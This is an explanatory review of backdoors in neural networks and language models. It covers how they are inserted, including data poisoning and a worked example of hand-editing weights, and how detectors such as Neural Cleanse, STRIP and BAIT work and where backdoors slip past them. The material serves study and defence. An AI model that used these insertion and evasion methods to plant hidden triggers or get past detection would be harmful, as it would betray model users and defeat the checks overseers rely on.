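# Handcrafted and automatically generated backdoors in neural networks: stealth, customisation and detection

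## What is a backdoor, and what counts as making one by hand?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model, or finds in it, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or any other condition the attacker can create. On all other inputs the model behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

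A neural network consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections, and weights, which are the numbers attached to those connections. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. An attacker can interfere with the architecture, the weights or the examples.

Research on backdoors grew up around image classifiers, and the standard definition comes from there. Take an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker has a pattern p and a mask m, an array the size of the image that holds 1 where the pattern should cover the picture and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is

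x' = (1 − m)x + m·p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Some attackers also use values in between, which blend the two. A backdoored classifier f has to meet two conditions: f(x) = y on clean images, and f(x') = t on triggered ones, where t is a target label that the attacker fixed in advance. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, state the second condition for every input. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, ask only that both hold with high probability, which is closer to what real networks do.

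A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. An attacker needs both to be high. If clean accuracy is poor, a user who tests the model on private data will reject it.

The formula does not cover every case. In a language model, the trigger is a piece of text and the target is a kind of answer, so the two conditions still apply but the masks and pixels do not. Some attackers have no particular target and only want wrong answers. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of attack, so it reports accuracy on triggered images, where lower is better for the attacker. These figures can't be compared directly with attack success rates from other papers.

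### BadNets, the basic example

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who cannot afford to train a network and outsources the training to a company. The user specifies the architecture, and the company can produce the weights in any way it likes. The user accepts the weights if the network scores well enough on test images that the company never saw.

The simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user has already fixed the architecture, so the attacker can't add one. Gu and colleagues got the same effect through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. They put the trigger on copies of some training images, gave those copies the label they wanted and trained the network on the copies and the original data together. Ordinary training then produced weights that handle both the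 normal task and the trigger.

They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and they failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger.

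The attack was harder to carry out on traffic signs. The aim was to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a trigger. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and they worked on 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs respectively. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

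The backdoor still partly worked after the network was retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network retrained from a detector without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger.

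### Universal and input-aware triggers

The yellow square is a universal trigger, meaning the same pattern works on every image. The attacker can print it once and reuse it, but a defender with a few clean images can search for one pattern that makes the model give the same answer on all of them.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) replaces the fixed pattern with an input-aware trigger, a pattern computed separately for each image. A second network, the generator g, takes an image x and produces a pattern g(x), which replaces p in the formula. The strict version also requires that different images get clearly different patterns and that a pattern made for one image fail on another, so an image x₁ carrying the pattern g(x₂) still gets its correct label. On three standard image sets, the matching pattern succeeded more than 99% of the time. When an image carried a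 pattern made for a different image, the network still gave the correct label in 88.2% to 96.8% of cases.

Nguyen and Tran remark that such triggers are hard to tell apart from adversarial noise, a different and older problem.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make an untampered model get it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe these inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. With a backdoor, someone has tampered with the model beforehand, so the attacker can choose the trigger freely. To fool an untampered sign detector with a sticker, an attacker must compute one that exploits that detector, whereas the BadNets attacker could choose a flower sticker.

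Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are partly meant to recognise a property of the input and treat inputs with that property differently.

A better way to tell a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation is to test the trigger on a clean model, one that nobody has tampered with. Counting the inputs on which the trigger works is not enough, because a single universal adversarial perturbation can also make a clean network misclassify many different images. In a version of the traffic-sign attack that aimed to cause any wrong answer, the yellow square lowered the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored detector classified only 1.3% of the marked signs correctly, so nearly all of the damage came from the tampering.

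Some attacks pass this check less clearly. Pang and colleagues had a program search for architectures that are easy to exploit, let the victim train the chosen one on clean data and then trained a generator to produce input-aware triggers for it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was 81.5%, compared with 59.7% for ResNet18, an ordinary architecture trained and attacked in the same way. The search therefore added about 22 points, but most of the effect did not depend on it. Whether this is a backdoor depends on the definition, because the attacker selected the architecture for its weakness but put nothing into the data or the weights. It qualifies as a borderline case if the definition includes behaviour an attacker finds in a model as well as behaviour an attacker inserts.

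### Where a backdoor can sit, and who could put it there

A backdoor can enter through the training data, the weights, the architecture or the compiled file, and each place is open to different people.

Anyone whose images or text end up in a training set can poison the data. This attacker may never see the finished model and does not control the training. Vassilev, in slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough to cause failures in generative models.

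An outsourced trainer, as in BadNets, has access to the model's weights, as does anyone who publishes trained models for others to download. These attackers can also poison the training data, but they don't need to, because they can edit the weights after training.

Someone who publishes a network design controls its architecture. People often copy network definitions from open-source projects, and small differences between versions of the same well-known network are common enough that one more would attract little attention. Bober-Irizar and colleagues distinguish three things a user might do with what the attacker supplies: run the model as it is, fine-tune it (continue training it on new data), or keep the design and train new weights from scratch. A backdoor in the layers and connections can survive training from scratch, which removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights.

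The last place an attacker can put a backdoor is the compiled file. A compiler translates a network into instructions for a particular chip, and Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that it can add a backdoor as it does so. The data, weights and architecture stay clean, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker might publish precompiled models, supply the compiler, or volunteer code to an existing one.

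It is unclear how often any of this happens outside laboratories. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings of many kinds. Some were for structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but no public analysis has shown that a trigger activates any of them, so Childress and colleagues treat them only as suspicious.

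### What "handcrafted" refers to

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) sorts them by criteria that include the stage of a system's life at which they happen and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The words "handcrafted" and "automatic" mix two other questions: which part the attacker altered, and how the attacker arrived at the content of that part.

BadNets shows why the questions need separate answers. A person chose the yellow square as the trigger, but training found the weights that respond to it. The attack is handcrafted in its trigger and automatic in its weights, so a single label would be wrong about one of them. In one variant, Gu and colleagues also adjusted the weights by hand. After training, they scaled up the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the trigger, so that the backdoor would better survive the transfer to Swedish signs.

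Other attacks differ in what they change and how much of the work is automated. Hong and colleagues edit the weights directly, without training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues write extra operations into the architecture, while Pang and colleagues use a search to choose the architecture. In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent invents the trigger phrase, writes the poisoned examples and starts the fine-tuning.

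| Attack | Part altered | How the attacker arrives at its content | How the attacker arrives at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, by Gu and colleagues | Training data, and through them the weights | A person marks and relabels images; training finds the weights | A person chooses it |
| Direct weight editing, by Hong and colleagues | Weights | Edits that follow a procedure a person designed | A person chooses it; in deeper networks, optimisation adjusts it |
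| Designed architectures, by Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Architecture | A person writes it | A person chooses it |
| Searched architectures, by Pang and colleagues | Architecture | A search program finds it | A trained generator computes one for each input |
| Agent-written poisoned data, by Li and colleagues | Training data, and through them the weights | An agent writes the data; fine-tuning finds the weights | The agent proposes it, given a topic and a target |

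Only the designed architectures are entirely handmade. The automated methods also rely on people, who supplied the agent's target and wrote the score that guides the architecture search. Handcrafting can likewise involve automation. Hong and colleagues used a program to measure which neurons were suitable and change them according to their rules, which took minutes on small networks and about an hour on the largest. A backdoor can reasonably be called handmade if a person specified its content or the rule that produces it, and automatically generated if a search, a trained generator or an agent found it while optimising a stated goal.

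The meaning of "handcrafted" depends on what each paper contributes. Hong and colleagues use it to describe weights, in contrast to BadNets-style poisoning. Li and colleagues use it for triggers that a person made up, so they count BadNets as a handcrafted attack. Bober-Irizar and colleagues apply the word both to their own first architecture and to the weight-editing attack they compare it against. The meaning of "backdoor" also varies. Li and colleagues say they use "backdoor attacks" only for those that work through data poisoning, so their general statements about backdoor attacks do not extend to edited weights or altered architectures.

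Two results look contradictory because "handcrafted" means different things in them. Hong and colleagues found that in most of their tests on image classifiers, backdoors made by editing weights withstood fine-tuning better than backdoors made by training. Their experiments mostly held the kind of trigger constant. Li and colleagues later reported that handcrafted backdoors in language models were easier to remove than those designed by an agent. Here "handcrafted" meant that a person had produced the triggers and poisoned data, and all the models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning. Both results can be true, and averaging them into a verdict on "handcrafted backdoors" would mix up two variables.

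## What do backdoor detectors look for?

Detectors look for side effects that a backdoor usually has, such as a cluster of odd training examples or a label that is unusually easy to make the model predict. They rely on these because the defender does not know the trigger and so cannot measure the model's errors on triggered inputs. The side effects depend on how the attacker made the backdoor, so a detector can work well on one kind of backdoor and miss another.

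Pang and colleagues sort defences into those that filter training data, those that inspect the model and those that inspect inputs while the model is in use. Defenders can also prune a model to try to remove a backdoor without finding it first, or compare the model's architecture with its specification. Some train a meta-classifier, a second model that learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

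### Statistics of the training data

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify planes with a trigger as birds. The poisoned training set then has two groups of images labelled "bird": many real birds and a few planes with the trigger. The groups are hard to separate by their pixels because ordinary photographs vary so much. They are easier to separate in the later layers of a trained network, which turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation. The representation keeps whatever helps the network choose a label, including the trigger, which is very useful for that purpose.

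Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a test on this. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the representation R(x) of every example with a given label and subtracts their average, R̂. The next step is to find the direction v along which the examples vary most. Each example gets an outlier score

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the average along that direction. A small group far from the rest stretches the data towards itself, so v tends to point at the poisoned examples and they get the highest scores. The defender deletes the top scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples thought possible, and trains a new network on what remains. Since the target label is unknown, this happens for every label, and some clean examples go too.

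Tran and colleagues proved that the test works if the averages of the two groups are far enough apart. If poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the examples with the label, and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, a squared distance of 6σ²/ε between the averages is enough. That is a distance of about 11σ at 5% poisoning and about 24σ at 1%, so the condition is harder to meet when the attacker poisons fewer examples.

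They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) as the trigger. With 250 poisoned examples, compared with 5,000 clean images per label, networks misclassified more than 90% of triggered test images. The poisoned examples left a clear trace in the representations. In one test, adding marked car images to the "cat" class raised the spread of its representations along v from 1,017 to 1,884, but raised the spread along the next direction only from 892 to 1,031. After they deleted the flagged examples and retrained the networks, the error rate on triggered images came within 1% of a clean network's.

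Activation clustering uses the same representations but splits those for each label into two clusters. With clean data, the split is more or less arbitrary and the clusters tend to be similar in size. A poisoned label tends to produce one large cluster and one small, compact one, and the defender can inspect or delete the small cluster.

Both methods fail if the network does not separate poisoned images from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that the network represented much like clean ones. The researchers gave the defence 800 images from the class that had been poisoned, including 100 poisoned ones, and had it pick the 135 most suspicious. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned, whereas a random selection would have included about 17 poisoned images.

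A more basic limit is that the defender needs the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model seldom has. Even with the data, the defender would find no poisoned examples if the attacker had edited the weights directly.

### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

A defender who has only the model can look for a backdoor by working backwards from the model's outputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) observed in *Neural Cleanse* that a universal trigger gives every image a shortcut to the target label. Getting a network to classify an arbitrary picture as a stop sign normally takes a large change to the picture. If "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor, changing the pixels under the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target label therefore can't be larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change needed for any other label.

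Neural Cleanse searches for this change one label at a time, using a small set of correctly labelled images. In the formula for a triggered image, x' = (1 − m)x + m·p, the mask m and the pattern p are now the unknowns. For each label t, the search adjusts them in small steps to minimise

loss(f(x'), t) + λ·|m|

The loss is small when the network outputs t, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. The pattern found may differ from the attacker's trigger, since the search can succeed with any pattern that uses the same shortcut.

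The last step is to decide whether one label's pattern is suspiciously small. Take an invented network with ten classes, whose patterns cover 30, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 pixels. The median is 99.5. The class at 30 lies 69.5 from the median and the others lie between 0.5 and 8.5 from it. The median of these ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out, Neural Cleanse scales this figure by a constant, 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. That gives about 5.9, and the class at 30 has an anomaly index of

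|30 − 99.5| / 5.9 ≈ 11.7

The usual threshold is 2, so the detector reports a backdoor and names this class as its target. If this class's pattern had 96 pixels instead of 30, the median would stay at 99.5, the scaled deviation would fall to about 5.2, and the class would score about 0.7. The smallest pattern would then be the one with 92 pixels, which would score about 1.4. That is below the threshold, so the network would pass.

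Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the class at 30 would inflate the spread used to judge it and would score only about 2.9. Detection also depends heavily on the trigger being small. If the other nine classes stayed the same, a backdoor whose smallest pattern covered 88 pixels would score just under 2 and escape detection.

An index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor than the common reading suggests, which *BELT* (2023) gives as a more than 95% chance that the model has one. The 95% comes from the bell curve and applies to a single value, but the defender picks out the most extreme of many classes. If the ten sizes in a clean network varied independently along a bell curve, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre about a fifth of the time. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*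 (2021) found that the threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-positive rates.

Clean networks can have shortcuts too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search found patterns that worked almost perfectly for unpoisoned classes. One pattern for CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane, and the network classified it as "airplane". The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a simple patch.

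Wang and colleagues assume that most labels have no backdoor, since otherwise the infected ones would not stand out. Their main case also needs a universal trigger. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that this kind of search fails when the trigger changes the style of the whole image. Pang and colleagues chose input-aware triggers partly because existing defences catch universal ones easily.

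Wang and colleagues first tested Neural Cleanse against BadNets and an earlier method called Trojan Attack, which computes a pattern that strongly activates particular neurons. In slides on the work, Wang describes that pattern as an automatically designed trigger. Both attacks produce a fixed patch, so success against them is little evidence that Neural Cleanse works against triggers that change with every image.

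### Testing inputs as they arrive

STRIP checks each input while the model is in use. It blends the image with several unrelated clean images and compares the network's predictions. A dog image blended with images of a ship, a truck and a frog should produce varied or uncertain predictions. If the dog image carries a universal trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps predicting the target label.

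STRIP measures variety with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. With ten classes, entropy is about 3.3 bits when all classes are equally likely, and about 0.7 bits when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and rejects the input if the average is below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean inputs.

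In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), STRIP tests a language model by mixing the prompt with random clean text and measuring the entropy of the first token (a word or part of a word) the model generates. *MetaBackdoor* tried this on a backdoor triggered by the prompt's length instead of a phrase. STRIP exposed the backdoor only when the added text reliably pushed the prompt past the set length. For prompts of length 25 to 34, the backdoored model's entropy was close to a clean model's. The test assumes that the trigger is something in the input that mixing leaves intact, but mixing changes the prompt's length, which is the trigger here.

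A backdoor can also show in the rest of the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored language models generate the target text with unusually high and steady confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock".

Tests of this kind can reject ordinary inputs even when the model is clean. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested UNMASK, a detector for models that write by filling in hidden words over several steps. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. With clean models and another 50 prompts, the rate was between 5.2% and 7.6%, depending on the setting. That is close to the intended rate, but it still means a false alarm for one in every 13 to 19 ordinary prompts.

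### Removing rarely used neurons

Many neurons in a large network hardly respond to ordinary inputs. Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor relies on some of these neurons. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by how active they are and deletes the least active ones until accuracy begins to drop. Fine-tuning on clean images then restores the lost accuracy and may weaken what remains of the backdoor.

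Fine-pruning does not show whether the model had a backdoor. It also fails, or greatly reduces accuracy, if the same neurons serve both the normal task and the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced the performance of one of their traffic-sign networks.

### Comparing a model with its specification

An architecture is a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges show where each result goes. If the defender has a trusted specification, a program can extract the graph from the delivered model, compare it with the specification and list any extra operations or connections. This comparison doesn't depend on the weights or the trigger, so it can find an added branch before anyone activates it.

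Reading the design by eye is a poor substitute. In their survey, Childress and colleagues conclude that basic inspection may find obvious branches but often misses backdoors spread over several branches or added by a compiler. They cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a sub-graph that the researchers had added.

Compiled models are harder to check because normal compilation also merges and rearranges operations, so a difference from the source design does not prove tampering. The defender has to know which changes are legitimate and check the graph that will run. The specification must also come from someone other than the attacker. If an attacker uses a search to find a weak architecture and a user adopts it, the delivered model will match its specification despite the weakness.

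### When the trigger and the answer are text

Trigger inversion suits image classifiers because pixel values can be changed gradually and there are few possible answers. With text, the search has to swap one token for another, which may change the target's likelihood erratically. The defender also does not know which answer to search for. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) considers a target sentence of seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

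Some words also lead to the suspected target because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". The defender has to exclude such words or the search will report them as triggers.

Shen and colleagues first searched for the trigger and the target together. On a model whose backdoor they knew, four search methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. In a larger test, five adapted methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

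BAIT searches only for the attacker's target response, not for the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. An attacker who trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" after a trigger therefore also trains it to continue "Click" with "this link". The poisoned examples may be only 1% of the data, but they are nearly the only ones in which the answer to an unrelated question begins that way. Given the first token, the model therefore tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for the probability of each further token, which was 0.78 for a LLaMA3-8B model with 1% of its data poisoned.

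The scanner takes 20 clean prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. For each starting token, it averages the model's predictions over the prompts, adds the most likely next token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the added tokens, and the scanner flags a model as backdoored if any sequence scores above 0.9. On a clean model, different prompts should lead to different continuations, which keeps the score low.

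Averages over only 20 prompts are noisy, so always taking the most likely token can make the search pick a wrong one. One backdoored model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". BAIT measures the entropy of the averaged prediction at every step. If the entropy is low, BAIT takes the top token, and if it is high, BAIT abandons the sequence. In between, it looks one step further along the five most likely tokens. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" reached only 0.17, so the search correctly chose "have".

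On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Its reported precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. GPT-4 wrote the triggers for most of the backdoored models, but this hardly tests BAIT because it does not analyse triggers. BAIT needs only output probabilities, and it flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Scanning time increases with vocabulary size, from about 290 seconds for LLaMA2-7B to about 2,400 seconds for Gemma-7B.

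BAIT depends on a fixed target text whose words predict one another. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to break these links, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. This required changing 40% of the training examples and cut the model's score on normal tasks to 67% of its original value. BAIT also failed to detect the length-triggered models in *MetaBackdoor*, which had smaller drawbacks for the attacker. It either found no target or returned an unrelated string.

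### Scanners from 2026

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, returned to searching for the trigger. They found that backdoored language models, which they call sleeper agents, tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and they used this to narrow the search. Their scanner has the model generate text from the marker that normally opens a user's turn, under 510 sampling settings, and collects phrases that recur in the output. It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs: attention from the rest of the prompt to the phrase is low, the entropy of the output drops, and the answer differs from the usual one.

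The candidate trigger does not have to match the real one exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The search needs no knowledge of the target, but the final decision used separate measures for fixed outputs and insecure code, so someone still has to choose what kind of bad behaviour to measure.

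Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two older scanners on their models. BAIT detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, while their own scanner detected 100% and 83%. ICLScan, which tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, detected 33% and 42%, even when the researchers gave it the exact target. Both older scanners did worse than in their original papers, but these were new models that the scanners' designers had not chosen.

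Memorisation may not help detectors when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's premise but does not measure its detection rate.

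*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead compares the changes fine-tuning made to a suspect model's weights with the changes it made to those of clean models. The scan flagged every backdoored model in the paper. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the scan flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. For one family of models, the threshold for flagging a model was based on a single clean example. Results like these apply only to the backdoors tested, and mathematical proofs show that some edited weights are practically impossible to tell from clean ones.

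| Detector | Access needed | Main assumption | First tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data and a network trained on it | Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's representations | Poisoned images with small fixed marks |
| Activation clustering | Training data and a network trained on it | Poisoned examples form a small cluster of their own | Poisoned data with fixed triggers that a person chose |
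| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some labelled clean inputs | A small universal trigger leads to one of a few infected labels | Fixed patches, some chosen by a person and some computed |
| STRIP | Output probabilities and clean inputs | The trigger works on any input and survives mixing | Image classifiers with universal triggers |
| Fine-pruning | Weights and clean inputs | The backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs rarely activate | Classifiers with backdoors from data poisoning |
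| Graph comparison | The graph that will run and a trusted specification | The attacker's operations are missing from the specification | No standard first test; it suits branches that a person added |
| BAIT | Output probabilities and 20 clean prompts | The target is a fixed text whose words predict one another | Poisoned language models, mostly with triggers written by GPT-4 |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | The model has memorised examples containing a fixed trigger | Fine-tuned language models with phrases that a person chose |
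| Weight scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights, and clean fine-tuned models for comparison | Installing a backdoor changes the weights differently from clean fine-tuning | Language models with backdoors from fine-tuning |

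## How is a backdoor written directly into a model's weights?

Researchers first tested most backdoor detectors on models that had acquired their backdoors through training. But an attacker can also add a backdoor to a trained model without further training, because the weights are numbers in a file and anyone who can write to the file can change them. The hard part is knowing which weights to change. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, Hong and colleagues showed that a person can write rules for choosing the weights and setting their values. The resulting backdoors work about as reliably as those made by poisoning the training data.

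An outsourced trainer, a model's publisher, or an employee of the firm that uses the model could edit its weights. None of them has to change the architecture. They don't need the original training data either, since a few dozen similar images from the internet are enough to measure how the neurons behave.

### A toy neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. In the networks that Hong and colleagues studied, it passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise:

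output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

A trained network can usually lose some neurons without making many more mistakes on ordinary images. The attack reuses such neurons to detect the trigger and connects them to the target label.

In an invented example, the trigger for a digit classifier is a four-pixel checkerboard in one corner, bright at the top left and bottom right and dark elsewhere. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker picks a neuron that the network hardly needs, gives it a weight of +1 for each pixel that should be bright and −1 for each that should be dark, and sets the bias to −1.5. With the trigger present, the neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the corner is all white, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5 and the output is 0. The sum is also −1.5 if the corner is all black, or if its left half is bright and its right half is dark. Neighbouring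 pixels in ordinary pictures tend to be similar, so the positive and negative contributions largely cancel and the bias keeps the output at 0.

The attacker then connects this neuron to the score for the target label, "0", with a weight of 20. Suppose a picture of a seven scores 8 for "7" and 1 for "0". With the trigger, the neuron outputs 0.5 and adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the score for "0", which rises to 11 and is now the highest. Without the trigger, the neuron outputs 0 and adds nothing, however large the weight is. The only change on clean images is the loss of whatever the neuron contributed before. If it used to add 0.2 to the score for "7", that score falls from 8 to 7.8 and the answer stays the same. Across thousands of test images, a few close decisions will change, so clean accuracy drops slightly.

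Hong and colleagues also show that a single neuron can compute the logical operation AND, OR or NOT. Combinations of these neurons can express any condition on yes-or-no inputs, so in principle an attacker could build in triggers much more elaborate than a patch. The paper's experiments used fixed patterns.

### Deeper networks and computed triggers

In a real network, the trigger's signal must pass through several layers before it reaches the output. The attacker therefore edits a chain of neurons and keeps it as separate as possible from the neurons that do the normal task. Earlier attacks that changed many weights very slightly are easy to undo with random noise or fine-tuning, while those that changed a few weights a great deal leave conspicuous outliers, so Hong and colleagues aimed for changes between these extremes.

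Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder to edit. Their early layers use small filters that each cover a few pixels at a time and slide across the whole picture, so changing one affects every part of the image. Hong and colleagues replaced some of the filters in one of their convolutional networks, but in others they kept the filters and adjusted the trigger to suit them.

The second approach is called a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker supplies a starting pattern, and a program alters its pixels in small steps so that it causes a larger change in the network's activity at a chosen layer. The attacker then edits only the layers after that one. The first step closely resembles the search for an adversarial example, since it computes an input that exploits the network's existing weights. However, it targets a hidden layer, and the edited weights carry the effect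 from there to the output.

All the backdoors in the main CIFAR-10 and face results used this approach. Their weights were handcrafted, but an automated search produced the final trigger. Comparisons with poisoning on these image sets can therefore reflect the trigger as well as how the backdoor was inserted.

### Success, accuracy and the amount of data

Hong and colleagues tested the method on four image sets: MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and PubFigs (faces of public figures). They used four kinds of network, from a small fully connected one, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, to the largest, Inception-ResNetV1, which they used for the faces. The triggers were a plain square, a checkerboard, a square of random colours and a watermark. Only the watermark was suitable for the face network, because the corners of photographs, which seldom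 contain any part of a face, had little effect on that network's output.

The main results cover 13 combinations of network, image set and trigger. In every one, editing the weights gave an attack success rate of at least 96% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The largest losses were on MNIST with the checkerboard, from 97% to 94%, and on SVHN with the random square, from 89% to 86%. Poisoned models had success rates between 93% and 100%, and most kept their accuracy equally well. The exception was a fully connected SVHN network with the square trigger, where poisoning cut accuracy from 81% to 74% and editing did not reduce it.

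Editing the weights needed much less data than poisoning. It took 50 to 250 images, while the poisoned models were trained on sets in which 5 to 20% of the images carried the trigger, or 2,500 to 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. When Hong and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 images available to each attacker, editing reached 100% success with 50, and poisoning needed at least 1,000 to come close.

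That figure is not a general minimum for poisoning, since Tran and colleagues succeeded with 250 images. Editing also requires full access to a finished model, so an attacker who can only slip images into a training set cannot use it. For an attacker who does have the model, editing takes fewer resources than poisoning, and it ran on a laptop without a specialised graphics processor.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

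The most informative tests of these backdoors are the ones a user could run on the finished model, especially those that Hong and colleagues also ran on poisoned models.

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its effect on the network's errors on clean data. A neuron that outputs 0 on every clean image has no effect on those errors, so fine-tuning leaves its incoming weights unchanged. The edited neurons just before the final layer behave much like the toy neuron in this respect. Fine-tuning on clean data works as a defence only if it changes the weights that hold the backdoor, and it largely fails to change the weights of these neurons.

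Hong and colleagues fine-tuned 12 pairs of models, one handcrafted and one poisoned in each pair, for five passes over the clean test images. Afterwards, the handcrafted backdoor had a higher success rate in nine pairs, the same rate in two and a lower rate in one. Its largest lead was 6 percentage points. The poisoned backdoors still worked 82% to 100% of the time, so this amount of fine-tuning was a weak defence against either kind. The researchers acknowledge that enough fine-tuning would remove any backdoor, because it amounts to training the network again.

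Fine-pruning gave mixed results. The researchers pruned convolutional filters until accuracy fell by 5%, then measured how often the trigger still worked. The table shows the results of both tests for the convolutional networks, with the poisoned model's success rate first in each pair.

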